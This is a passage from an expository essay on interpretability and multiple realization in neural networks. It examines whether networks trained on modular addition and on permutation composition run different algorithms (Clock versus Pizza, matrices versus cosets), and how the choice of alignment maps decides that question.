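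We shouldn't take these numbers as counts of different mechanisms. For a second network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues list every formula that fits. One amounts to "not both, and at least one" and another to "neither both nor none". When two formulas use the same two neurons, they differ only in which half of each neuron's range we call 1, a difference as trivial as renumbering the neurons. Other mappings arise because two neurons do the same job, which also happens in language models.

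Some of the disagreements are about real differences, though. One circuit in that second network has 24 readings. In one, the output copies one neuron, and in another, it reverses a different neuron. Normal inputs always give these two neurons opposite values, so both readings fit the data. Overwriting one neuron and leaving the other alone could show which one the output depends on. The method for interpreting circuits didn't require this test, so part of the excess of readings comes from a weak standard of evidence. The search for mappings did use interventions and still rarely found just one mapping.

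*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that exact agreement between two models under interventions does not determine where in the low-level model each high-level variable is. An alignment map is supposed to identify these locations, but in these small networks several maps do so equally well and in different ways.

A claim of multiple realization depends on whether two networks run the same algorithm, and we can't judge that if each network runs several and we can choose freely among them. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may still be content with any explanation that works. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which posit different things but make the same predictions.

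### Allowing only linear maps

The obvious remedy is to ban flexible maps. Many researchers accept the linear representation hypothesis, that networks encode information along directions in activation space. This is plausible because a neuron first takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so later layers can easily use information that a weighted sum can extract.

Sutter and colleagues ran a good test of this remedy on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task involves three pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the objects match in the middle pair and in at least one other pair. One algorithm checks whether the first and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, then answers yes if either is true. Another checks whether the middle pair matches and whether either outer pair matches, then answers yes if both are true. The two algorithms always give the same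 answer. For each algorithm, the researchers trained a network to use it by intervening during training and rewarding the answers the algorithm predicted.

With linear maps, each network got a perfect score for the algorithm it was trained on. The score for the other algorithm was about 0.75 in the network trained on the first algorithm and about 0.65 in the network trained on the second. Maps that left the neurons unchanged worked equally well, because training had put the variables in particular neurons. With non-linear maps, the differences almost disappeared, and each network appeared to run both algorithms.

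This is the best evidence for the linear restriction, but it comes from networks that the researchers trained to store the variables simply, which ordinary training may not do. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks (which read a sequence one item at a time) that store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's length. A linear map cannot separate identity from position in these networks. They knew of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that required a non-linear map, though some features need more than one dimension.

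The restriction can also be too loose. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that linear maps can connect causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one test, a map that combined a rotation with a further linear step made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations alone failed on tasks that needed more flexibility. So even among linear maps, a wider class captures some real variables that a narrower one misses, but also admits more false ones.

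### Charging for complexity

Researchers could allow complex maps but report how accurate a match is at each level of complexity, and give more credit to simple maps. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, a non-linear map with eight layers succeeded throughout training, maps with one or two layers succeeded only later, and a linear map came close only at the end. A single score would not show these differences. Training seems to have moved the relevant information into a form that is easier to extract.

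It is hard to decide how much complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. Interpretability researchers had the same problem with probes, small models trained to read a variable off a network's activations. A powerful enough probe can learn to compute the variable itself, and researchers never agreed on how powerful a probe should be. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to settle this for alignment maps either. They lean towards linear representations because linear scores followed the model's own progress, but admit that they can't support this intuition with an argument. Choosing the simplest explanation also doesn't always leave only one, as Méloux and colleagues found in their networks. They ask why one extra node should be enough to rule out an entirely different algorithm.

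Comparing a map's score against controls seems more useful than setting a fixed penalty for complexity. If a type of map scores 0.95 on a trained network, we should also check its score on an untrained copy and on rival algorithms. If it scores 0.95 on all of them, the map is performing the computation we credited to the network. This comparison doesn't settle which maps to allow.

### Thin implementation, demanding explanation

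Geiger, Harding and Icard instead accept that, with no limits on translation, a network implements every algorithm the theorem covers. Implementation in this thin sense still gives us control, since we know which intervention will produce each result the algorithm predicts. But they deny that it is enough for a good explanation, because beyond explaining the behaviour we have already observed, we almost always also want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after more training.

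Their example is a child who can tell whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation. If the child really uses the two-step algorithm, and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we should expect the child to succeed with arrows too. A map that only lists the shapes and faces gives us no reason to expect this.

Sutter and colleagues' experiments directly test this proposal. In the main language experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names the map had seen in training, and accuracy did not distinguish the trained model from the untrained one. When the researchers trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, they could no longer find a match for the untrained model, even with complex maps. The trained model still scored perfectly with a non-linear map and fairly high with a linear one.

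This makes the reply more convincing than a restriction to linear maps. It also fits the earlier dispute about kinds, because requiring a map to generalize means requiring its realizer sets to be projectible. The list-like map from the proof fails for the same reason that "jade is green" failed when every sample was jadeite.

But the result also shows that catching a spurious map depends heavily on the choice of new inputs. The untrained model passed the first test, which already used unseen sentences, and failed only when the researchers thought to change the names. Geiger, Harding and Icard may also be too reassured by how hard the spurious maps are to learn. The map for the stored first object was hard to learn, but the maps for the untrained language models took only two passes through a million interventions.

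The control that thin implementation provides is less informative than it sounds, because we learn nothing from it about how the network normally produces its output. To build the list-like map, we have to work out what the algorithm would output after each intervention and then find a hidden state that produces the same result. We therefore learn how to steer the network from the algorithm and the network's output.

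### Fixing the maps before comparing networks

How we classify the two networks that Sutter and colleagues trained on different algorithms for the same task depends on which maps we allow. If we allow only linear maps, the networks share a function but run different algorithms, which makes them a good candidate for multiple realization of that function. If we allow any reversible map, each network runs both algorithms, so the difference disappears. If we allow no translation at all, even the rotated "and" network no longer has the same variables as the original.

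Whether two networks share an algorithm therefore depends on the class of maps permitted. Researchers have to choose this class before they see the scores, because otherwise they can always widen it until the networks match or narrow it until they differ. They also have to use the same class for both networks. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* similarly defines the representations it compares by linear maps that may not stretch the activations. It also notes that several alignment maps can still exist for the same pair of models.

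This relativity doesn't make the question arbitrary. Polger and Shapiro's conditions are also relative to systems of classification, and we can have good reasons for choosing one. For a neural network, the best reason is probably that the network's later layers could extract the variable the same way the map does. Geiger, Harding and Icard similarly expect an algorithm to predict behaviour on new inputs only if its variables correspond to something native to the way the system works. A researcher who claims that two networks run the same algorithm should be able to name the permitted maps, show that they fail on untrained networks, and show that they still work on kinds of input that weren't used to find them.

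## Modular addition: two algorithms or one

Modular addition works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 6 = 2 because we subtract 12 whenever a sum reaches 12 or more. This is addition modulo 12, or mod 12, and other whole numbers can replace 12. In 2023, researchers reported that small networks learn at least two algorithms for this task. In 2025, other researchers examined the same kinds of network, including two of the original trained models, and concluded that they all use the same algorithm.

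Modular addition suits a dispute about multiple realization because it has so few inputs. With a modulus of 59, there are only 3,481 pairs of numbers, so a researcher can check a network on every pair. Two networks that get every pair right compute the same function, so the disagreement is only about how they compute it.

### Adding on a circle

Suppose we place the numbers 0 to 11 around a circle, 30 degrees apart. To add 8 and 6 modulo 12, the Clock algorithm adds their angles, 240 and 180 degrees. The total is 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, so the answer is the number at 60 degrees, 2.

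A network stores a point as two coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle. To add the angles α and β, it has to multiply coordinates:

cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α · cos β + cos α · sin β

Neurons that take a weighted sum and set negative results to zero are not well suited to multiplying two inputs. Attention can do this more easily because it multiplies values computed from the input by weights that also depend on the input.

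The Pizza algorithm doesn't need multiplication. It averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle, and then doubles that point's angle. The average of 8 and 6 lies at 210 degrees, and doubling this gives 420 degrees, so the answer is again 2. Here are some other pairs:

| Pair | Average of the two points | Distance from centre | Angle | Doubled angle | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
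| 8, 6 | (−0.75, −0.43) | 0.87 | 210° | 420° = 60° | 2 |
| 7, 7 | (−0.87, −0.50) | 1.00 | 210° | 420° = 60° | 2 |
| 11, 3 | (0.43, 0.25) | 0.50 | 30° | 60° | 2 |
| 8, 2 | (0, 0) | 0 | none | none | 10 |
| 7, 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | none | none | 8 |

The averages of pairs that add up to 2 lie on one line through the centre, some at 30 degrees and some at 210. Doubling either angle gives 60 degrees. The lines for different answers divide the disc into slices, like a pizza.

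Absolute values are enough to double the angle approximately. If the average is (x, y), the point with coordinates |x| − |y| and (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 lies at roughly twice the angle of (x, y). For 8 and 6, these coordinates are 0.32 and 0.61, which give a direction of about 63 degrees, and the nearest number on the circle is 2. Two neurons can compute an absolute value, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

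The last two rows of the table show where the Pizza fails. The numbers 8 and 2 are opposite each other, so their average is the centre of the circle. The average of 7 and 1 is also the centre, but the correct answers are 10 and 8. Later steps get the same input for both pairs, so a Pizza with only one circle gets at least one of them wrong.

The networks give each possible answer a score and output the answer with the highest one. If γ is the angle of a possible answer, the scores are:

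Clock: cos(α + β − γ)

Pizza: |cos((α − β)/2)| · cos(α + β − γ)

The extra factor in the Pizza's score is the distance of the average from the centre. It is 1 if the two inputs are the same and 0 if they are opposite.

Networks reduce this problem by using several circles with different frequencies. On a circle of frequency k, consecutive numbers are k/n of a full turn apart, where n is the modulus. With a modulus of 59 and a frequency of 17, the numbers 8 and 34 are 177 degrees apart, and their average is only 0.03 from the centre. With a frequency of 3, they are 116 degrees apart, and their average is 0.53 from the centre. If the network adds the scores from both circles, the frequency-3 circle can compensate for the weakness of the frequency-17 circle.

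### Two algorithms

The Clock comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues' *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained a one-layer transformer to add mod 113, using 30% of the possible pairs. It soon memorized these, but needed about 10,000 passes through the training data before it could answer the remaining pairs. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking".

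The trained network placed the numbers on circles and relied on five frequencies. A sum of five Clock scores accounted for 95% of the variance in its outputs. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs sharply raised the loss (the measure of error that training reduces), while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%. The researchers concluded that the network adds angles using the two trigonometric formulas.

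These experiments are strong evidence for the circles and their frequencies. They are weaker evidence about how the network combines the two numbers, because the Pizza's score also contains cos(α + β − γ).

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studied that step in one-layer transformers that add mod 59. One model had ordinary attention. The other had constant attention, which gives both inputs the same fixed weight and so cannot multiply one by the other. The paper proposed two measures to tell the algorithms apart.

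Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a score responds to small changes in the two inputs' stored positions. The Pizza uses only the sum of the two positions, so the responses are the same and gradient symmetricity is 1. In the Clock, the effect of changing one input depends on the other, so the responses usually differ. Distance irrelevance measures how little the correct answer's score depends on the difference between the inputs. It should be low for the Pizza and high for the Clock.

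| | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy using only three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

Zhong and colleagues also left each model with only one circle. The constant-attention model then got only 32.8% of pairs right, and none at certain distances between the inputs, as expected of the Pizza algorithm. The other model's accuracy did not depend on distance. On a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention model's scores, and the Clock formula about 75%.

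"The Clock and the Pizza" reports results from many networks trained at different attention rates, which range from constant attention (0) to ordinary attention (1). Networks with low rates mostly learned Pizzas and those with high rates mostly learned Clocks, with a fairly sharp change in between. The change came at a higher rate in wider networks. After several tries, a very wide network with fully ordinary attention also learned a Pizza. So the architecture makes one algorithm more likely but does not determine which one a network learns.

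These comparisons left out many networks. Only about a third of the successful one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles, and the others seemed to arrange them in lines or more complicated curves. Later work suggests that many of these shapes came from the plotting method, which had paired waves of different frequencies.

### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later argued, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), that Clocks, Pizzas and simpler networks without attention all follow one abstract algorithm, modelled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem.

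The theorem lets us split one modular sum into smaller ones. Suppose we want 50 + 51 mod 91. Since 91 = 7 × 13, we can add mod 7 and mod 13 instead. Mod 7, the inputs are 1 and 2, so the answer leaves a remainder of 3. Mod 13, they are 11 and 12, so the answer leaves a remainder of 10. The only number from 0 to 90 that meets both conditions is 10.

Each condition picks out a coset, a set of numbers that share a remainder. For the first condition, these are 3, 10, 17 and so on. The language model Llama-3.1-8B seems to do something similar. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), it uses several circles for ordinary addition. When it adds 8 and 6, a circle that repeats every 5 numbers cannot distinguish 14 from 4, 9 or 19, but a circle that repeats every 20 numbers can.

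A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors, so the theorem doesn't help. McCracken and colleagues therefore define an approximate coset, a set of numbers that are close together on a circle of a given frequency. With frequency 17, the nearest numbers to 0 are 7 and 52, followed by 14 and 45. With frequency 3, they are 20 and 39, followed by 40 and 19. Each group also includes 0, which is the only number they share, so an answer that belongs to both groups must be 0. The network adds up scores from the circles instead of literally intersecting the groups, and the right answer is the one that scores well on every circle.

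They also estimated how many frequencies a network needs. Let δ be the required lead of the right answer over every other answer, as a share of its maximum score, and let ρ be the desired probability of achieving it. Then the number of frequencies m should satisfy

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For an even chance of a lead of about 16%, this simplifies to m > ln n. The threshold is about 4.7 for a modulus of 113, close to the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found. For a modulus of 4,999 it is only 8.5, although almost 2,500 frequencies are available. The derivation assumes random frequencies and equally strong circles and uses rough approximations, so we shouldn't read much into the exact figures. But the number of frequencies in trained networks did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

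The range of networks is much wider than in the earlier studies. It includes networks with one to four layers, moduli from 3 to 4,999, and layers of up to about 40,000 neurons. For the main tests, the researchers trained ten seeds for each combination of two training settings. They found that a neuron in the first layer nearly always starts from the sum of two simple waves, one for each input:

cos(α + φ) + cos(β + ψ)

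The phases φ and ψ determine which inputs the neuron responds to most. When the researchers replaced the neurons' actual values with fitted waves, accuracy stayed at 100% over much of the range of settings. In the later layers of transformers, the waves also had to include terms that depend on α + β.

This finding can be reconciled with that of Nanda and colleagues, who needed products of sines and cosines to describe most of their neurons. They fitted the neurons' outputs, while McCracken and colleagues fitted the sums that neurons compute before cutting off negative values. Cutting off part of a simple wave creates these products. The newer description shows that the first layer can start without any multiplication.

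The logarithmic rule does not hold for networks with a single hidden layer that receive each number as a separate on/off input instead of learning positions for the numbers. These networks use all the available frequencies. McCracken and colleagues do not know why adding a layer or learned positions reduces the number of frequencies so much.

### Discs and tori

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, made a stronger claim about the original dispute. They proved that the phases determine the shape of the first layer's states. If φ = ψ in every neuron, we can rewrite a neuron's starting sum as

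cos φ · (cos α + cos β) − sin φ · (sin α + sin β)

All neurons of the same frequency then depend on two numbers, cos α + cos β and sin α + sin β. These are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's average, so the states fill a disc. If φ and ψ vary independently, the neurons depend on four numbers, cos α, sin α, cos β and sin β. The states then form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one direction around it for each input. Under the theorem's assumptions, the Clock's circle cannot appear at this stage.

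The researchers downloaded the two models that Zhong and colleagues had used as their main examples. In both the Pizza model and the Clock model, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation among neurons of one frequency, and the states formed a disc. The Clock model's neurons also responded most strongly when the two inputs were close together, which was supposed to be a feature of the Pizza model.

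They then trained four types of network: transformers with constant attention, transformers with ordinary attention, networks that add the two inputs' positions before the first layer, and networks that concatenate them, placing one list of coordinates after the other. The main text gives a total of 703 networks, but the appendices give 703 of each type. They used 100 seeds per model for a separate analysis of shapes in networks with one to three layers. The first three types mostly had discs in the first layer, while the networks with concatenated inputs had tori.

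Zhong and colleagues had already noticed that concatenation gave "radically different" results, with very high distance irrelevance. The phases explain this. In the networks that McCracken and colleagues describe, a neuron with phases φ and ψ adds an amount proportional to cos(γ + φ + ψ) to the score of the answer at angle γ. If φ = ψ, the output phase is twice the input phase, which He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, measured in networks with summed inputs. If we add up the contributions of many such neurons with evenly spread phases, the total score is proportional to:

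Equal phases: |cos((α − β)/2)| · cos(α + β − γ)

Independent phases: cos(α + β − γ)

The first formula is the Pizza's and the second is the Clock's. The distance factor disappears because the neurons cover every combination of phases, so changing α or β only changes which neurons respond. A network with a torus can therefore produce the Clock's scores without multiplying its inputs, so high distance irrelevance is not good evidence that a network uses the Clock's procedure.

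The case against the Clock is less complete for the transformers with ordinary attention. Zhong and colleagues' Clock model did equally well at all distances even with one circle, which a perfect disc cannot explain. For opposite inputs, both coordinates of the disc are close to zero, so the remaining 1% of the variation might decide the answer. Slightly different phases could produce that variation. So could attention, since Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a few neurons in such networks that already respond to α + β. One way to test whether the variation matters would be to remove everything except the disc and check whether the model starts to fail on nearly opposite inputs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared only the shapes of the states, which can't show whether it does.

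They also recalculated the two older measures and found that neither always separates networks with constant attention from those with ordinary attention, which is a fair criticism of using the measures to label individual networks. But their conclusion that the two groups are very close on every measure is too strong, because the statistical distance between them on gradient symmetricity was 0.78, which they classify in their table as a "very strong difference".

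### How many realizers

As abstract algorithms, the Clock and the Pizza meet [Polger and Shapiro's conditions](#) for multiple realization. Once the Clock has combined its inputs, all pairs that add up to 2 produce the same state. In the Pizza, those pairs produce states spread along a line, and pairs with different sums can produce the same state at the centre. Renumbering or rotation can't remove this difference, as with the two networks for "exclusive or".

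The trained transformers are a much weaker case. Those with ordinary attention vary widely and overlap with those that have constant attention. Zhong and colleagues also suspected that some networks were hybrids, and saw a Pizza-like pattern appear early in one Clock's training and then fade. The difference is probably one of degree, and it doesn't meet the size condition because it isn't clearly larger than the variation within one architecture.

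McCracken and colleagues reached their single algorithm partly by describing the networks more coarsely, which they acknowledge. They describe the earlier mechanisms as "different realizations of one algorithmic template". In an appendix, they place this template at what the vision scientist David Marr called the computational level, which concerns what problem a system solves rather than how. At that level, the Clock and the Pizza could both exist and still count as one algorithm. Bechtel and Mundale raised the same problem of grain about minds and brains, though here the coarse description hides a difference rather than creating one.

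The template is still informative. It excludes networks that simply store a table of answers, and it supports predictions about untried moduli, such as roughly how many frequencies a network will use. In Kim's terms, it is projectible in those respects. It doesn't predict which pairs of inputs will be difficult for a network, because that depends on the network's phases and frequencies.

The disc in the Clock model is a real discovery, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues did not need a coarser description to find it. They looked at the same trained model as Zhong and colleagues, at the stage where the two algorithms were supposed to differ, and mostly found the Pizza's disc.

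They do need one to include the torus. They argue that every disc is a linear projection of a torus, and that all four types of network break up the same map from a torus to a circle in different ways. But this map takes a pair of numbers to their sum, and any network that starts with numbers on circles and gets the right answers must compute it somehow. Finding it in all four types therefore adds little to what we already knew about their shared function.

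A projection also loses information. We can calculate a point on the disc from a point on the torus, but not the other way round. For example, 8 + 2 and 7 + 1 are different points on the torus but the same point on the disc. Causal abstraction allows only reversible translations, so they cannot turn one shape into the other.

The disc and the torus therefore remain two realizers of modular addition. They produce the answer differently, and this difference is large compared with the variation within each type. If a network has to work with a single frequency, only the torus can handle opposite inputs. In networks that add the inputs first, however, the disc results from the design and not from training alone, because every neuron receives only the sum and so has to treat both inputs alike.

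Which frequencies a network uses matters less. He et al. showed that the frequencies within a neuron compete during training and that the starting weights largely determine the winner, so networks trained from different seeds can end up with different frequencies. With a prime modulus, we can turn any frequency into any other by multiplying all the numbers by a constant, which preserves addition. Changing the frequency is therefore much like renumbering neurons, although it changes which pairs of numbers are nearly opposite.

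Networks that share an algorithm can still differ in how robust they are and how quickly they learn a new task. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks with concatenated inputs to add mod 31, using many different weight-update rules. Every rule that led to grokking produced the same periodic computation, and none produced the Pizza algorithm. Under a standard rule, the computation was concentrated in the equivalent of about 154 of the first layer's 256 neurons, while a modified rule spread it over about 254. The spread-out networks were more robust when the researchers deleted neurons at random. The concentrated ones learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using neurons that addition had left unused.

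## Composing permutations: two accounts of similar networks

The main Clock and Pizza models had different kinds of attention, so there was some reason to expect different mechanisms. A second dispute concerns networks that share a design and are all trained to combine two permutations, or reorderings, into one. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that these networks multiply matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the set-up and concluded that the networks sort the permutations into cosets, much as numbers can be sorted by their remainders. The two conclusions might identify two realizers of one function, but they might also be different descriptions of the same mechanism.

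### Six permutations of three objects

A permutation is a rule for reordering objects. Three objects have six permutations, which we can name by the order they produce from ABC. ABC, BCA and CAB take an even number of swaps, and ACB, BAC and CBA take an odd number. If we swap the first two objects and then the last two, ABC becomes BAC and then BCA. If we make the same swaps in the opposite order, we get CAB, so the order of the inputs matters, unlike in addition.

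ABC and BAC form a subgroup, because combining them never produces a third permutation. Both leave the last object where it is. Doing some fixed permutation after each of them, or before each of them, gives a coset. The first method groups the permutations by where they put C, and the second groups them by which object they put last:

| Cosets by the place of C | Cosets by the last object |
|---|---|
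| C first: CAB, CBA | A last: BCA, CBA |
| C second: ACB, BCA | B last: ACB, CAB |
| C last: ABC, BAC | C last: ABC, BAC |

### Multiplying matrices

If the three places are the corners of an equilateral triangle, every permutation is a rotation or reflection of the triangle. We can write each one as a 2 × 2 matrix, and multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. Mathematicians call such an assignment of matrices a representation. The algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues proposed has three steps:

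1. Turn the two inputs into matrices.
2. Multiply them.
3. For each possible answer, multiply the result by the matrix that undoes that answer, and add up the diagonal entries.

For the right answer, the last product is the identity matrix, whose diagonal sums to 2. For a wrong answer, it is either a reflection, whose diagonal sums to 0, or a rotation by a third of a turn, whose diagonal sums to −1. The circles in modular addition are a special case in which every matrix is a rotation.

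Their main example was a network with one hidden layer that composes permutations of five objects. The 120 permutations have several irreducible representations, meaning ones that cannot be split into smaller representations, and the network used two of them. The "sign" representation is 1 for even permutations and −1 for odd ones. The "standard" representation uses 4 × 4 matrices and treats the permutations as symmetries of five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Of the 128 hidden neurons, 119 belonged to the standard representation, 7 belonged to the sign representation, and 2 never fired. The scores the algorithm predicts for these two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores, and removing the rest did not increase the loss.

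The evidence for the second step, the multiplication, was weaker. Only 11.3% of the variance in the standard neurons corresponded to the matrix of the product. Removing that part raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. But the network's scores are weighted sums of these neurons, so some of their activity must depend on the product in any network that answers correctly, whatever method it uses.

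Chughtai and colleagues then trained fully connected networks and transformers on seven tasks, with four seeds each. The tasks were addition with two moduli, combining the symmetries of polygons with 59 and 61 sides, composing permutations of five and of six objects, and composing only the even permutations of five. They found the same family of algorithms in every case, but the representations differed. Across 50 further seeds on permutations of five objects, networks most often learned the sign and standard representations, sometimes learned others, and never learned the one with 6 × 6 matrices. The number of representations each network learned also varied. They took the shared family of algorithms as evidence for weak universality and the differing representations as evidence against strong universality.

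### Sorting into cosets

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks to compose permutations of five objects and 100 to compose permutations of six. They found that what one neuron received from each input, before the cut-off at zero, took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of a certain subgroup. They then compared every neuron with all 156 subgroups for five objects and all 1,455 for six. More than 99% of the neurons showed some concentration on cosets, and for most of them it was nearly perfect. In 126 of the 128 networks for five objects, removing the neurons without this concentration left the accuracy unchanged.

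We can scale their explanation down to three objects. C ends up last exactly when the second permutation takes its last object from the place where the first permutation put C. A neuron can check this by adding one number for each input:

| | Second input puts A last: −1 | B last: 0 | C last: 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input puts C first: 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| C second: 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| C last: −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

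The sum is zero in the three cases where C ends up last. The neuron cuts off negative sums, so it fires in only three of the other six cases. A second neuron, with all signs reversed, fires in the remaining three. When either neuron fires, the network raises the score of every permutation that does not put C last. It does the same for each of the nine combinations of an object and a place, so only the right answer gets every increase.

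This procedure involves no matrices, but it can produce the same scores as the matrix algorithm. Suppose every increase is one point:

| Possible answer | Objects in the right place | Score from cosets | Score from matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Wrong by one swap | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Every object misplaced | 0 | 3 | −1 |

The scores always differ by four, and adding the same number to every score does not change the network's answer. Stander and colleagues proved a more general link between counting shared cosets and the scores that the matrix algorithm predicts. So if a network's output matches those predictions, that is no reason to prefer the matrix explanation to the coset one.

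### Tests that could not tell the accounts apart

Stander and colleagues rejected the matrix account for several reasons. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication except for the sign, where it only means multiplying 1 and −1. The output weights of neurons that shared a coset had an average correlation of 81.4%, while the correlation was about zero for neurons whose subgroups were merely of the same type. Neurons for one type of subgroup could also belong to different representations in different runs.

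Further interventions tested whether the neurons work by cancellation. If they do, reversing the sign of one input's contribution should ruin the network, while reversing both should do no harm. Random noise with an average of 1 should do more harm than noise with an average of −1, because it makes neurons fire when their sum should be zero. Replacing the cut-off with an absolute value should help, since one neuron can then do the work of two. All these predictions were correct. The last result seemed to count most against the matrix account, which gave no reason to expect it.

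McCracken and colleagues later described this work as refuting the claim that the matrix algorithm is universal, and saw the cosets as a counterpart to their approximate cosets in addition. But Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated the interventions on 128 networks that add mod 53. Because 53 is prime, this task has no subgroups apart from the trivial ones (zero alone and the whole set), so the coset account can't be true of these networks. The average accuracies were:

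| Intervention | Five objects, Stander and colleagues | Addition mod 53, Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Use the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

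Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value also reduced the loss in both cases. Wu and colleagues explain this with the identity max(0, z) = (z + |z|)/2. In their account of these networks, the z/2 terms cancel when the output sums the neurons, so using |z| roughly doubles the useful part, whether or not the neurons represent cosets. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but passing them is only weak evidence for it, because networks with a different mechanism also pass.

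### Both descriptions at once

Wu and colleagues then showed that the two accounts largely describe the same weights. In the example with three objects, the neuron assigned 1, 0 and −1 to the three places. If we draw the triangle with one corner at the top, the horizontal positions of its corners are about 0.87, 0 and −0.87, which are the same numbers on a smaller scale. The number the neuron assigns is therefore proportional to the horizontal position of the corner to which the first permutation moves C. This position comes from the permutation's matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues' account requires, and it is the same for all permutations that put C in the same place, as Stander and colleagues' account requires.

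Neither description implies the other. A neuron that assigned 1, 0 and 0 to the places would respect the cosets but would not belong to a single irreducible representation, because its values don't sum to zero. A neuron that read off the position of some other point on the triangle could belong to the representation but have a different value for each of the six permutations. Wu and colleagues proved that an input weight pattern fits both descriptions exactly when it has the form in the example, in which the matrices move a small set of points among themselves and the neuron reads off one coordinate. For the standard representation of five objects, the set has five points.

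This also explained why networks trained on five objects from different seeds learned one representation much more often than another, even though both use 4 × 4 matrices. The common one needs a set of five points and the rare one a set of ten. A complete circuit has a neuron for every pair of points, so the first needs at least 25 neurons and the second at least 100.

Wu and colleagues measured how much each account explains by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for the real network. A program builds an idealized network from the account and calculates how far its scores can differ from the real network's. If the right answer leads by more than that in the idealized network, the real network must also get it right. With the coset account, the proven minimum was 0% for all 100 networks trained on five objects. With the combined account, it averaged 50.4%, and the proof took about a third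 of the time needed to check every input. The minimum was near 100% for roughly half the networks and 0% for most of the others.

A guarantee of 0% doesn't refute an explanation, because the program has to use the worst case for anything the explanation leaves open. The coset account, for example, doesn't specify which values a neuron assigns to the cosets. The matrix account, which doesn't specify how the neurons carry out the multiplication, was not tested separately. So both accounts were right about individual neurons, but neither gave the complete algorithm.

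The latest theoretical work, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), supports the part about representations. It studies an idealized training process for networks that square each neuron's sum instead of cutting it off. It proves that, from random starting weights, every neuron almost surely ends up with one irreducible representation, or with one and its mirror image. The theorem covers any finite group, including the groups in all the tasks above. It does not imply that neurons are constant on cosets, so the coset pattern needs a further explanation.

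### Multiplication as relabelled addition

An unsuitable description can also make one algorithm look like two. Earlier researchers found that networks use a few frequencies for modular addition but all of them for modular multiplication. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, traced the difference to the order in which those researchers had listed the numbers.

With a prime modulus, we can write every number except zero as a power of one suitable number. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are:

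| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, mod 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The exponent is the number's discrete logarithm. To multiply 4 by 6, we add their exponents, 4 and 3. The sum is 7, or 1 modulo 6, so the product is 3¹, or 3. Direct multiplication gives the same result, since 24 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. Multiplication mod 7 is therefore addition mod 6 with the numbers relabeled.

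Nguyen trained a one-layer transformer to multiply mod 113. With the numbers in their usual order, none of its 512 MLP neurons had more than 85% of its activity at a single frequency. When the numbers were reordered by their discrete logarithms, 496 did, and the network's stored positions for the numbers relied on only four frequencies. One of these, 56, half of 112, only separates even logarithms from odd ones, much as the sign separates even permutations from odd ones. The pattern held for ten primes and about 80% of seeds, though the frequencies varied.

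The algorithm is the same, but the two tasks barely differ. The transformer receives each number as an arbitrary token, and nothing in the input places 5 between 4 and 6. Renaming the tokens of a network that adds mod 112 makes it multiply mod 113, without any change to its weights. The starting weights are random and don't depend on the names, so we should expect training to find the same algorithm for both tasks. The result is therefore weak evidence that networks reuse algorithms across different tasks. It also doesn't show that the network uses the Clock rather than the Pizza, since both use a few frequencies and Nguyen reports no test that distinguishes them.

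### Rival descriptions and rival realizers

Before we count realizers, we have to know whether two descriptions that fit well conflict, and if so, which is right. One neuron can fit both the matrix description and the coset description, so the two descriptions do not give us two realizers. To find out whether two networks differ, we should apply the same description to both.

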